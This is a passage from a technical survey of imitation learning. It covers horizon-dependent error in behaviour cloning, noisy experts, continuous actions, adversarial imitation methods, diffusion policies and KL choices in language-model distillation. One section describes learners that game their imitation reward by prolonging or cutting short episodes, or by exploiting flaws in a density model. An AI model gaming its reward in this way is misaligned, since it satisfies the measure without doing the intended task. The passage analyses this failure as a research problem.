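A simplified version of the example in their proof shows why. Suppose each trace has 100 steps, the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and one trace in 1,000 takes place in fog. The learner can choose between only two policies. The "fair-weather" policy copies the expert perfectly except in fog, where it gives the expert's action a probability of 0.01 at every step. The "careless" policy takes a wrong first action in a third of traces and otherwise copies the expert perfectly.

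| | Fair-weather policy | Careless policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traces that depart from the expert's | 0.1% | 33% |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.001 | 0.184 |
| Log loss per trace, 100 steps (nats) | 0.461 | 0.405 |
| Log loss per trace, 200 steps (nats) | 0.921 | 0.405 |

Minimizing log loss selects the careless policy, although its squared Hellinger distance is 184 times larger than the fair-weather policy's. More traces wouldn't help, because these figures are exact averages. The fair-weather policy can ruin a foggy trace only once, but log loss adds log 100 nats at every step, or 461 nats for the trace. With 200 steps that total doubles, and even a policy that went wrong in 60% of traces would have a lower log loss. If the fair-weather policy gave one of the expert's actions in fog a probability of zero, its log loss would be infinite, and any policy with a finite loss would rank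 above it.

Whether log loss is wrong to select the careless policy depends on what happens in fog. If all traces matter about equally, the fair-weather policy loses at most 0.1% of the possible reward, while the careless one loses up to a third. A designer who fears a fatal crash in fog might prefer the careless policy because they know about the crash, but log loss would select it even if foggy traces were harmless.

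Rohatgi and colleagues also bound the amplification factor. If the expert's probability for an action is never more than W times the probability that an available policy gives it, the factor is at most about (H log W)/δ, where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The bound depends on δ because a sample can be unlucky. If fog occurs in only one trace in 100,000, the fair-weather policy has an expected log loss of 0.005 nats, far below the careless policy's. But 1,000 traces have a 1% chance of including a foggy one, which alone would raise the fair-weather policy's measured average by 0.46 nats. Minimizing log loss would then select the careless policy.

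### A bounded loss on whole traces

The recordings do contain enough information to avoid this growth with the horizon. Rohatgi and colleagues extract it with the *ρ-estimator*, a method from statistics that compares each available policy π with each rival π′. For every expert trace, let x be the probability that π gives to the recorded actions, divided by the probability that π′ gives to them. The estimator adds up

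τ(x) = (1 − √x)/(1 + √x)

over the traces. A policy's score is its highest total against any rival, and the estimator picks the policy with the lowest score. With −log x in place of τ(x), the same procedure would pick the policy with the lowest log loss. The difference is that τ(x) always lies between −1 and 1, so one extreme trace can't dominate the total.

In the fog example, τ is about −0.10 on an ordinary trace, which favours the fair-weather policy, and almost 1 on a foggy trace, which counts against it. One foggy trace therefore outweighs about ten ordinary ones. With log loss, it outweighs more than 1,100. There are 999 ordinary traces for each foggy one, so the ρ-estimator picks the fair-weather policy, while log loss rejects it.

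Its approximation factor doesn't depend on the horizon, but theproof gives a large constant, 68. If the best available policy has a squared Hellinger distance of 0.001, the bound with unlimited traces is 0.068, and the bound is vacuous once the best distance exceeds about 0.015. The true factor may be much smaller than 68.

The method is hard to use with a neural network. The designer can't list all the policies a network can represent, so training has to search for a good policy and its strongest rival at the same time. Log loss is a sum with one term per action, but τ applies to a product of ratios over the whole trace. Over a long trace that product is usually enormous or tiny, and τ is almost flat at those extremes, so a small improvement to the policy would hardly change its score.

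The search is easy when there are few candidates, and Rohatgi and colleagues use this to deal with unlucky samples. They divide the traces into groups, train one policy with log loss on each of several groups, and use the ρ-estimator on the remaining traces to choose among these policies. This removes the division by δ but not the factor of H.

### Why a better loss per step isn't enough

A loss capped at each step can still favor the worse policy, because a sum over steps counts a mistake every time it recurs, even when the first occurrence has already ruined the trace. In the fog example, 0-1 disagreement adds at most 1 per step. The fair-weather policy, which is the better one, averages 0.099 per trace, and the careless policy averages 0.333. With 400 steps, the averages are 0.396 and 0.333, so the careless policy has the lower loss.

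Rohatgi and colleagues prove a more general limit for learners that choose a separate rule for each step, in order, and can't revise earlier rules in light of what the expert does later. In the worst case, such a learner's approximation factor is at least proportional to H, even if it knows the expert's exact probabilities up to the current step and takes its own earlier rules into account. The limit applies to every method that minimises a sum of separate losses for the steps, and to some methods that query the expert during training.

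The theorem may matter less in practice than it first appears, because in the task used to prove it, the best available policy has a squared Hellinger distance of only 2^(−H). With 50 steps, 50 times that distance is still less than a ten-trillionth. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether the barrier still holds when the best available policy has an error of ordinary size. Their result for log loss doesn't have this limitation, as the fog example shows.

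When the expert's probabilities are available, as with a teacher language model, the loss can use them. Rohatgi and colleagues replace the learner's probability q inside the logarithm with (1 − λ)q + λp, where p is the expert's probability and λ is tiny. For 100 steps and 1,000 traces, their choice of λ is one in ten million, so the loss on any single action can exceed that of an exact copy by at most about 16 nats. The factor is then finite and grows roughly in proportion to H. Mixing the probabilities of whole traces in equal parts caps the extra loss on a trace at log 2 and makes the factor a constant, but this loss has the same awkward product over the trace as the ρ-estimator.

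Some of the difficulty may be unavoidable for any fast algorithm. Rohatgi and colleagues study simple sequence models that choose each token using a weighted sum of fixed features. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm that uses only recordings can achieve a factor that grows more slowly than every power of H. This does not rule out a factor such as √H. For models with only two possible tokens, they give an algorithm that learns the sequence in blocks of K steps and reduces the factor to about H/K, but its running time rises steeply with K.

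### Learning a clean policy from a noisy expert

A learner that can copy the expert perfectly may still have a problem if the expert makes slips. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) model these slips with a noise level η. At each step, the expert follows a clean policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise samples an action from a noise distribution. The noise might represent typos, or bad tokens that a language model occasionally samples in a long calculation. The designer wants the clean policy but can only observe the noisy one.

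Plain behaviour cloning copies the expert's random errors. A designer who knows the noise distribution can correct for this by mixing the same noise into each candidate policy before computing its log loss. This finds the expert's noise-free policy with enough demonstrations, but the number required can grow like (1 − η)^(−H), where η is the probability of an error at each step and H is the number of steps.

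Exponential growth can arise when one wrong action makes the rest of the trace useless, as when a wrong turn leaves the expert wandering at random. Only a trace with no earlier slips can then show what the clean policy does near the end. At a noise level of 0.1, one trace in 194 has no slips in 50 steps, and one in 1.4 billion has none in 200. Sriraman and colleagues prove that no method using only recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. The problem is small if slips are rare compared with the length of the trace. At a noise level of 0.001, 82% of 200-step traces contain no slips.

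The learner can avoid most of this harm by asking the noisy expert what to do in situations the learner itself reaches, as DAgger does. The expert's answers are still sometimes wrong, but the learner doesn't have to follow them, so a wrong answer doesn't have to lead it into worse situations. The learner can also average out the noise over many answers.

The table compares their bounds for a noise level of 0.1, leaving out constant factors. Here ε is the desired squared Hellinger distance from the clean expert's traces, and |Π| is the number of policies available to the learner, including the clean policy.

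| Clean expert | Unit | Recordings, 50 steps | Recordings, 200 steps | Queries, 50 steps | Queries, 200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May act at random | log\|Π\|/ε² traces | 2,100 | 16 billion | 3,100 | 49,000 |
| Always takes the same action | log\|Π\|/ε traces | 260 | 1.9 billion | 1.2 | 1.2 |

For an expert who may act at random, learning from recordings and querying the expert have similar bounds at 50 steps, and the missing constants could make either bound the larger one. At 200 steps, the bound for recordings is more than 300,000 times larger than the bound for querying. By contrast, Rajaraman and colleagues showed that querying a clean expert can't help in the worst case.

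The figures in 1.2 assume that the noise spreads thinly over many actions. They hold even if the designer doesn't know the noise distribution, as long as the right action stays more likely than any particular wrong one. This means 1 − η > ηρ, where ρ is the highest probability that the noise gives to any one action. A condition like this is necessary because we can't tell from recordings alone whether a driver who brakes late one time in ten does so by mistake or on purpose.

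### What the noisy-expert experiments found

The theory also suggests a small change to on-policy distillation. Researchers usually generate the training text by sampling from the student's probabilities, even if the finished student will generate *greedily*, always choosing its most probable token. Sriraman and colleagues' bound uses the situations that the learner will reach in use. Their practical method, NAIL, therefore has the student generate the training text greedily, and compares its full probabilities with the teacher's along that text. The theory permits either direction of KL.

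The first test of NAIL was adding 31 numbers modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after division by 7). A small transformer had to write the running total after each number. The clean expert was a nearly perfect model. The noisy expert replaced each of that model's totals with a random digit with probability 0.2, and after the first wrong total it made all later ones random. Only about one noisy trace in 340 was correct throughout. With the noisy expert, NAIL reached perfect accuracy using either KL direction, while behaviour cloning and ordinary on-policy distillation had learned nothing after more than a million traces. With the clean expert, behaviour cloning learned fastest.

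Greedy generation has an unusually large advantage here. A student that perfectly matches the noisy expert's probabilities gives the right total a probability of 0.83 at each step, so it never makes an error when it generates greedily but gets all 31 totals right only 0.3% of the time when it samples. After the first error, the expert's answers become useless. Sriraman and colleagues intended this kind of noise as a worst case, and a real teacher can often give useful advice after a student's mistake. When they trained with mixtures of forward and reverse KL and greedy generation, every mixture eventually reached perfect accuracy. The choice of situations therefore mattered more for the final result than the direction of KL, although the direction affected how fast the student learned.

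Their other test used GSM-8K, a set of school math word problems. The teacher was a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters. The student was a version with 270 million parameters, which solved 9.09% of the problems before training. They varied the teacher's *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable as it rises. The teacher solved 59.89% of the problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4.

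With the temperature-1 teacher, all the on-policy methods did much better than behaviour cloning, and the forward-KL versions reached about 40%. With the temperature-4 teacher, behaviour cloning and ordinary on-policy distillation both ended at 0%, below the untrained student. In their main text, Sriraman and colleagues describe only the reverse-KL version of NAIL as working, but they report in an appendix that both versions rose above 9.09%.

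A student can therefore improve by learning from a teacher that never solves a problem itself. This is less surprising given that raising the temperature from 1 to 4 changes the probabilities of the teacher's next tokens but not their order, so the most probable token stays the same. A teacher with systematic errors would be a harder test. The student was also smaller than its teacher, so misspecification may explain part of the advantage of on-policy training with the temperature-1 teacher.

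### Continuous actions

Like the f-divergences, 0-1 disagreement does not depend on how similar two actions are. A learner that steers at 10.000001 degrees when the expert steers at exactly 10 therefore gets no credit for being close under either log loss or 0-1 loss. If the learner instead outputs a bell curve of fixed width around its chosen angle, log loss becomes squared error with a different scale and an added constant.

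Squared error does recognise a near miss. Unfortunately, a tiny squared error on expert traces may still allow a disastrous run. Suppose x is a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane. On a sloping road, each step multiplies this distance by 1.5 and adds the driver's steering correction u:

next x = 1.5x + u.

The expert always applies u = −x, which halves the distance to the centre at each step. If every demonstration starts exactly at the centre, x stays at 0 and the demonstrations contain only u = 0. A learner that always applies u = 0.000001 has a squared error of one trillionth on this data. But when it controls the system, it is 7 millimetres off centre after 20 steps and 22 metres off after 40.

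Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) compared the learner's squared action error on expert traces with the squared gap between the expert's and learner's runs from the same starting point, counting differences in both situations and actions. They proved that the gap can exceed the error by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) builds on these theorems.

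This can happen even when the expert is good at recovering from disturbances. Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the system is *stable* under the expert's control, meaning that the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially. If the system is unstable without the expert, as the car is, every learning method has some task on which its error grows exponentially. Changing the loss can't prevent this, because the expert's recordings may not show how to correct the deviations that the learner will cause.

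If the system is stable even with no control, the result covers a narrower class of learners, those that choose each action from the current situation alone by a smooth rule and whose added randomness, if any, doesn't depend on the situation. Such a learner can destabilise a stable system by reacting to it wrongly. Suppose the car now follows next x = 0.5x + u, and the expert doesn't steer. A learner that applies u = x + 0.000001 has the same tiny squared error when x is 0. But the car then follows next x = 1.5x + 0.000001, and again ends up 22 metres off after 40 steps.

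This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, under which errors grow at most quadratically with the horizon. The bound depends on how often the learner's action differs from the expert's, and here the actions differ at every step.

### Chunks, nudges and bins

Robot designers often use *action chunking*, in which the learner chooses several actions at once and carries them out without making new observations. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long chunks keep errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without control. During a chunk, the learner can't react to the effects of its own errors, and those effects have time to shrink because the system is stable.

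In the stable version of the car example, the learner's wrong reaction multiplies a deviation by about 58 in ten steps. If the learner looks only once every ten steps and repeats its first wrong correction throughout the chunk, the deviation doubles. If only the first of the ten corrections is wrong, the deviation shrinks to 0.3% of its original size. So chunking helps most when the later actions in a chunk are accurate.

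Chunking would be a poor choice for the car on the sloping road, where an uncorrected deviation grows 58-fold in ten steps. But Zhang and colleagues point out that many robots meet the stability condition because of how designers build them. The learned policy chooses a target position for the robot's hand, and a separate fast controller moves the hand towards it and corrects small disturbances along the way.

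For systems that are unstable without control, the demonstrations themselves have to change. Zhang and colleagues add small random nudges to the expert's actions while recording some of the traces. On the sloping road, the nudges would push the car slightly off centre, and the recordings would show the expert correcting by −x for many values of x. Zhang and colleagues prove that such recordings can prevent errors from growing exponentially, without later queries to the expert. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, sufficiently large nudges improved performance about as much as more complicated methods that collect data over several rounds.

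This seems to conflict with Sriraman and colleagues' result, where noise in the expert's actions made recordings almost useless. In their worst case the expert never recovers from a slip, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume an expert who does, so a disturbed trace contains the corrections the learner needs. This explanation fits some of Sriraman and colleagues' runs, in which a little noise helped behaviour cloning on shorter additions. Nudges also have to be safe, so they can't be used near a cliff edge.

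A designer can instead make log loss usable by *quantising* the actions, which means mapping each one to a value in a finite set. For example, rounding steering angles to the nearest degree makes 10 and 10.000001 the same action. Cao and Xie (2026) analyse behaviour cloning with log loss on quantised actions in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*.

Rounding causes an error that more data cannot remove. The recorded situations follow from the expert's exact steering, but the learner can only use rounded angles, so it reaches slightly different situations even if it predicts every rounded action correctly. Cao and Xie prove that the resulting loss of reward grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable along the expert's traces and a small change in the situation only slightly changes the probabilities of the rounded actions. In the stable car example,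 if the learner gets everything else right and rounding shifts each correction by at most 1 centimetre, the car is never more than 2 centimetres off.

Cao and Xie's smoothness condition measures the change in probabilities with total variation, or with a relaxed version that ignores differences between actions below a chosen size. They show that smoothness in Wasserstein distance would not be enough. For a policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, it only requires nearby situations to produce nearby actions, and a learner can meet that requirement and still make exponential errors.

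How the designer groups actions also matters. Equal bins put a fixed limit on the rounding error for every possible action. Some robot systems instead train a neural network to compress actions into a small set of codes, which can represent the expert's usual actions very accurately. But a low average error on the demonstrations is little evidence of a low error on other actions, and a slight change in the situation may switch the code to one for a very different movement. Cao and Xie show that such a quantiser can greatly reduce reward despite its low error on the demonstrations. They also propose adding a model of how the environment responds, which removes the smoothness requirement and makes the rounding term grow more slowly with the horizon.

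## Experiments comparing losses in simulated control

A standard test case for imitation losses is an obstacle that an expert can pass on either side. Ke and colleagues describe a racing driver who sometimes steers left around it and sometimes right. A learner that averages the two steering angles drives straight into the obstacle.

Suppose the driver passes the obstacle on each side half the time, steering at about −10 or +10 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 degree around each. Any angle between −4 and +4 degrees hits the obstacle. If the learner always steers at the same angle a, its average squared error is a² + 101. The error is 201 for copying one of the driver's two routes but only 101 for driving straight ahead, so the angle that minimizes squared error hits the obstacle.

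Log loss has the same problem if the learner can only output a bell curve of fixed width. The table compares three of the options available to a learner that can also choose the width.

| | Straight ahead (centre 0, width 1) | Both routes (centre 0, width 10) | Right only (centre 10, width 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that hit the obstacle | almost all | 31% | almost none |
| Forward KL | 49.3 | 1.6 | 99.3 |
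| Reverse KL | 42.7 | 18.1 | 0.69 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Forward KL is lowest for the wide curve, because the learner needs reasonable probability at both −10 and +10, and a single bell curve can't provide that without also covering the middle. Reverse KL is lowest for the learner that always goes right. The driver also goes right, but half as often, so this learner's reverse KL is log 2.

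Picking one route also has a drawback. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that a robot may need the alternatives when something blocks its usual solution. All three divergences would be zero for a learner that could output two narrow bell curves.

### Small tasks with exact distances

In 2019, Ke and colleagues tested these predictions on tasks small enough to calculate every distance exactly. One task had a single situation and three actions, a, b and c. The expert took a and b half the time each. The learner could always take a, always take b, or follow a mixed policy that took a and b 28% of the time each and c the other 44%.

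Reverse KL is 0.69 for always taking a and infinite for the mixed policy, because the expert never takes c. Forward KL is infinite for always taking a and 0.58 for the mixed policy. Jensen-Shannon divergence is only slightly lower for the mixed policy, at 0.184 compared with 0.216 for always taking a. If the mixed policy took c more than half the time, Jensen-Shannon would be lower for always taking a, as it is for going right in the obstacle example. Ke and colleagues varied this noise and found that preferences under Jensen-Shannon fell between those under the two KL divergences.

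Their other small task was a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre square and an expert who went around it on either side. They listed every policy that chose one of four moves in each square. The policy with the lowest reverse KL took one of the expert's routes, while forward KL and Jensen-Shannon were lowest for policies that went between the two routes. Learners trained with discriminators instead of exact distances showed the same pattern.

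These results follow almost directly from the definitions once the learner's options are fixed, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it. Ke and colleagues also trained simulated robots in MuJoCo, where reverse KL earned more reward than GAIL on three tasks and about the same on three others. But the experts were trained by reinforcement learning and each had only one way of doing its task, so the obstacle argument can't explain the difference. Both methods also kept getting stuck, so Ke and colleagues mixed some of the true reward into the training signal.

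### Adversarial imitation, step by step

GAIL, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, repeats four steps:

1. The learner acts in a simulator, which records its situation-action pairs.
2. The discriminator trains on expert and learner pairs in equal numbers. For each pair it outputs D, the probability that the pair came from the expert.
3. Each of the learner's pairs gets a reward that rises with D, such as log D or −log(1 − D).
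4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy slightly to increase its total reward.

Suppose the learner at the obstacle goes left 60% of the time, straight 30% and right 10%, while the expert goes left and right equally often. An ideal discriminator outputs D = p/(p + q), where p is the expert's frequency and q the learner's, so D is 0.45 for left, 0 for straight and 0.83 for right. If the reward is −log(1 − D), the learner gets 0.61 for left, 0 for straight and 1.79 for right, so it starts going right more often.

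When the learner matches the expert, the discriminator can do no better than guess, so its output D is 0.5 for every pair. As explained earlier, the discriminator's log loss gives a lower bound on the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

The policy must change slowly because the rewards are only valid for the current learner. A learner that fully maximised the rewards above would always go right. The next ideal discriminator would then give D = 1 for left and 0.33 for right, and another full update would make the learner always go left. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) addresses this by penalising moves away from the previous policy. With an ideal discriminator, this version guarantees an improvement even after large updates.

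### Changing the divergence by changing the reward

An ideal discriminator determines the ratio p/q, and different functions of this ratio correspond to different divergences. The table gives the reward for pairs that the expert visits a quarter as often as the learner does, equally often, and four times as often.

| Method and reward | A quarter as often | Equally often | Four times as often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
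| GAIL, log D | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.22 |
| GAIL, −log(1 − D) | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| AIRL, log(p/q) | −1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| FAIRL, (p/q) log(q/p) | 0.35 | 0 | −5.55 |

AIRL's reward, averaged over the learner's own behaviour, equals the negative of the reverse KL between the learner's and the expert's state-action distributions. Ghasemipour and colleagues designed FAIRL, a forward-KL counterpart, to find out why adversarial methods often beat behaviour cloning. AIRL differs from cloning in both the direction of the KL and the distributions it compares, whereas FAIRL differs only in the distributions.

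Ghasemipour and colleagues' general recipe, which uses the discriminator's estimate of the divergence as the reward, seemed to fail for forward KL. The ideal reward for a state-action pair is p/q, and its average over the learner's behaviour is Σ q(p/q) = Σ p = 1 for any learner that gives some probability to everything the expert does. At the obstacle, the rewards are 0.83 for left, 0 for straight and 5 for right, and their average is 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 5 ≈ 1. They concluded that a constant average gives the policy no training signal.

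That conclusion seems too strong. A reinforcement learning algorithm normally holds the reward fixed while it changes the policy. Since 5 is still better than 0.83, the learner would move to the right, as it should. Ke and colleagues trained learners with forward KL in this way on their small tasks.

FAIRL's reward averages to minus the forward KL, so it avoids the constant average. But at the obstacle it gives 0.15 for left, 0 for straight and −8.05 for right. If these rewards were held fixed, the learner, which already goes right too rarely, would do so even less often. Ghasemipour and colleagues note the reward's odd shape and suggest that it makes the learner close in on the expert's behaviour from outside. It is unclear whether a learner trained this way minimises forward KL.

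All the methods were trained on four simulated robots, using one step in twenty from each expert trace. These are the average rewards after training on four traces, when the learner takes its most probable action.

| Robot | Behaviour cloning | AIRL | FAIRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 |
| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 |

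Both adversarial methods did far better than cloning and scored close to each other. Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that the advantage comes from matching the expert's situations, not from the direction of KL. The doubt about FAIRL weakens this comparison, but their DAgger results support the same conclusion. DAgger uses forward KL between the expert's and learner's actions, including in situations the learner reaches, and with 32 traces it scored about as well as the adversarial methods.

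They left open whether reverse KL is better when an expert has several ways of doing a task, because their experts had only one. They also didn't train GAIL, so their comparison with Jensen-Shannon is purely theoretical.

The size of cloning's disadvantage depends on the set-up. In *Imitation with Neural Density Models* (Kim, Jindal and colleagues, 2021), cloning trained on a single complete trace from a slower HalfCheetah expert scored 2,674, against the expert's 4,142. Cloning also did comparatively well in Foster and colleagues' MuJoCo experiments, described earlier.

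### Letting training choose the divergence

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *f-GAIL*, replaced the fixed divergence with a neural network that can represent many f-divergences. They trained the discriminator to find the divergence that is largest between the expert and the learner, and trained the learner to reduce it. They reasoned that a larger measured difference gives the learner more to improve.

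The "largest" f-divergence is hard to define here, because multiplying f by ten gives another f-divergence that is ten times larger. The search therefore has no maximum until the learner matches the expert. In practice, the size of the network and the amount of training must limit the search, and the divergence it finds may depend on both.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on balancing a pole and on five MuJoCo tasks. With four traces on Walker, it scored 4,448, compared with 2,728 for GAIL and 848 for behavioral cloning. Their detailed results include exceptions to their claim that it beat every other method on all tasks. For example, cloning scored higher on Hopper with four traces, and AIRL scored higher on HalfCheetah with 25.

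Their results also suggest being cautious about attributing differences in reward to the divergence. AIRL and Ke and colleagues' reverse-KL method both minimise reverse KL between footprints, but with four traces on Walker, AIRL earned 1,327 and the other method earned 3,577. With 25 traces on HalfCheetah, AIRL earned more, at 4,501 compared with 2,952. Two methods that minimise the same divergence can therefore differ in reward as much as methods that minimise different ones.

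### Learners that exploit the measure

Adversarial methods sum rewards over an episode, while footprints are averages per step. Ghasemipour and colleagues' derivation relies on episodes having the same length, or the same chance of ending at every step. A learner that can affect how long an episode lasts can increase its total reward without becoming more like the expert.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) attributes the problem to these methods implicitly giving zero reward after an episode ends. Suppose the expert leaves a maze in 20 steps and the reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative. A perfect copy earns 0.69 per step, or 13.9 in total. A learner that wanders for 1,000 steps earns 105, even if the discriminator gives each step only a 10% chance of being the expert's.

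The reward log D is never positive, so the learner can score higher by ending the episode early. If the expert walks for 1,000 steps, a perfect copy scores −693. A learner that falls over immediately scores −4.6, even if the discriminator assigns only a 1% probability that it was the expert. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this problem termination bias and the opposite problem survival bias. In its experiments, GAIL with log D failed to learn when an episode could end in several ways.

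These biases can also make a method look better than it is. In the standard Hopper and Walker tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls, so a positive reward encourages it to stay upright whatever the expert does. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* observes that −log(1 − D) has worked well in such tasks.

Its remedy is to add a final state where the learner stays after an episode ends, and to learn a reward for that state too. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that this requires changes to each simulated environment. The remedy can also reward failure. If finding the exit and falling into a pit both lead to the same final state, the learner may earn most of the available reward by falling into the pit.

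Measuring the loss in the learner's own situations causes a different problem, because the learner can lower its loss by going where the expert is easy to copy. Ke and colleagues describe a learner that drives off the track at once, then copies the expert's off-track actions perfectly. It disagrees with the expert once in 1,000 steps, so its average 0-1 disagreement is 0.001. A learner that stays on the track but makes a small mistake on 1% of steps averages 0.01. Reverse KL would penalise the first departure very heavily, because the expert never drives off the track.

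Kim and colleagues found a clear case of exploitation in a method without a discriminator. They fitted a probability model to the expert's situation-action pairs, then rewarded the learner for varied behaviour and for reaching pairs to which the model gave high probability. On Ant, one type of model had false peaks in probability, and the learner settled on them. It scored 555, compared with 4,293 for a learner with a better model and 4,362 for the expert. This is an example of extremal Goodhart, because optimisation took the learner to pairs where the model was wrong.

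A discriminator can also tell expert from learner by something irrelevant to the task. Suppose all the expert's footage is from the morning and the learner drives in the afternoon. A discriminator that relies on shadows can be right every time, so good and bad driving earn the same low reward. This resembles Christiano's example of the star that Arthur can't collect, but here no change in driving would help.

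The robots in these experiments observe lists of numbers instead of camera images, which gives the discriminator fewer irrelevant details to use. Kim and colleagues note that adversarial imitation performs poorly on visual tasks, and such details may be one reason.

### Diffusion, flow matching and plain regression

Many robot designers now use *diffusion* or *flow-matching* policies, which turn random noise into an action over several steps. To train a flow-matching policy, the designer takes an expert action a and some noise z, mixes them as ta + (1 − t)z for a random t between 0 and 1, and trains a network to predict a − z from the mixture. To produce an action, the policy starts from fresh noise and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction the network predicts.

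The network still trains with squared error, so it predicts averages. According to *MARS Policy* (2026), the method can represent several choices because it starts from a random point. At the obstacle, a start above zero leads to about +10 degrees and a start below zero to about −10. The policy can therefore copy both routes, and for several years this was a popular explanation of why such policies outperformed regression.

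*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) tested that explanation on 28 common benchmarks, using the same network designs for regression as for flow matching, which earlier comparisons generally hadn't done. The two methods performed about equally on most tasks. Flow matching was more than 5% better on only a handful, mainly those that required high precision.

They also looked for separate choices in the trained flow policies. In one task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block and could go around either side of it. From a symmetrical position, every sampled action went the same way. Replacing random actions with the average of 64 samples hardly affected success on three tasks:

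| Task | Random starting noise | Average of 64 actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing the T-shaped block | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen tasks | 99% | 97% |
| Hanging a tool | 80% | 76% |

A policy that had learned both routes around an obstacle would have crashed when its actions were averaged.

In another test, Pan and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations with recordings from a deterministic policy. Flow matching's success rate fell from 78% to 72%, while regression's rose from 58% to 64%. They point out that flow matching still did better when the demonstrations had no variety to copy. But its lead shrank from 20 points to 8, so the variety in human demonstrations may explain some of the original difference.

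To find what did help, Pan and colleagues built a policy that makes a prediction and refines it once. They trained both steps with squared error and added noise during training, but the policy uses no noise when it acts. It performed about as well as flow matching, while neither the extra step nor the noise helped by itself. They attribute the benefit to more plausible actions in unfamiliar situations, which can happen even when the loss on held-out data is no lower.

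In 2026, Datres and colleagues similarly found, using a test for situations with multiple valid actions, that standard robot simulations contain few of them, and regression remained competitive there. They therefore also used artificial navigation tasks and a physical robot task that could be done in two valid ways.

They prove that diffusion and flow policies have limits when several choices do exist. If a small change in the noise changes the action only slightly, some noise values must produce actions between the expert's choices. At the obstacle, suppose the steering angle changes by at most 10 degrees per unit of noise. Crossing the 8 dangerous degrees then takes at least 0.8 units of noise. If that range is centered on zero, where normally distributed noise is most concentrated, at least 31% of runs crash. Reducing this to 1% would require the angle to change by about 320 degrees per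 unit of noise.

Another type of policy uses a hidden code to select a route. Training usually includes a penalty that limits how much the code can reveal about the expert's action. To distinguish two equally common routes, the code must carry log 2, or about 0.69, nats of information. Datres and colleagues show that too strong a penalty can remove this information.

A policy that can represent both routes may still drive badly. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports that a basic diffusion policy in simulated driving could express a choice between left and right, but behaved inconsistently in complex city driving without a planned route. One possible cause is that the policy chooses at random again at each step. If it picks left or right with equal probability five times before its position commits it to one side, all five choices agree only one time in sixteen. *Diffusion-2BC* adds a regression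 branch during training to give the network a steadier signal, then removes it before the policy drives.

These results suggest that obstacles with more than one route around them are a real problem for regression, but are less common in standard benchmarks than the problem's prominence implies. If the data contain only one route per situation, a more complex policy may help little, except on tasks that need high precision.

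### What a known reward can measure

Simulators let researchers run a learner many times and measure the imitation gap directly. If the expert is another trained policy, they can also calculate its action probabilities. Neither is usually possible when the expert is a human driver.

A learner can earn a high reward without copying the expert closely. Kim and colleagues compared versions of their method that gave different weights to varied behaviour. On HalfCheetah, where the expert earned 4,142, one version earned 5,658 by running faster than the expert. Another earned 4,511 and matched the expert's actions more closely. Its reverse KL was 0.17, compared with 0.35 for the faster version, on a scale where a random policy scores 1. The faster version is better if the goal is speed, but worse if the learner is meant to stand in for that particular expert.

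Researchers can also use the known reward to help the method they are testing. Ghasemipour and colleagues kept the version of each learner that earned the most reward in trial runs, and Ke and colleagues used the true reward in training. Kim and colleagues instead chose versions by their method's own reward. This is closer to the situation of a designer who uses imitation because nobody can write down the true reward.

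## Experiments comparing losses when one language model copies another

Given any text, a teacher language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A designer who can read these probabilities can compute forward or reverse KL exactly at each token. A designer who can read only the teacher's answers, as with many commercial models, can still train on them with the log loss.

The teacher's probabilities also contain more information than a recorded answer. If the teacher would continue a proof with "so" 60% of the time and "hence" 40% of the time, a recorded answer shows only one of these words, and not how likely each was.

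### Which divergence, and on whose text

The designer has to choose a divergence and whose text to measure it on. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) set out the four combinations in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* and relate each to an older kind of training.

| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher's text | Standard distillation, similar to behaviour cloning | Similar to reinforcement learning from fixed recordings |
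| Student's text | Similar to DAgger | The usual form of on-policy distillation |

Training with forward KL pulls the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's, as in supervised learning. Reverse KL works like reinforcement learning with a reward for every token. The reward is log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for the token and q is the student's, which is the same form as AIRL's reward.

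Standard distillation and the usual on-policy method are the two pairings that come from comparing whole texts, as with traces in general.

Most on-policy methods also make an approximation by treating the student's text as fixed. They improve the prediction at each position but ignore how each token affects the ones after it. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) point out in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* that this gives a different gradient from that of reverse KL between whole texts, even though the two losses have the same value.

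### Origins in 2023

In *MiniLLM* (2023), Gu, Dong and colleagues argued that a small student can't reproduce everything a large teacher might write, and that forward KL therefore makes it write things the teacher almost never would. They trained students to follow instructions by minimising reverse KL over whole responses, which accounts for each token's effect on later ones. These students outperformed those trained with standard distillation on all five test sets.

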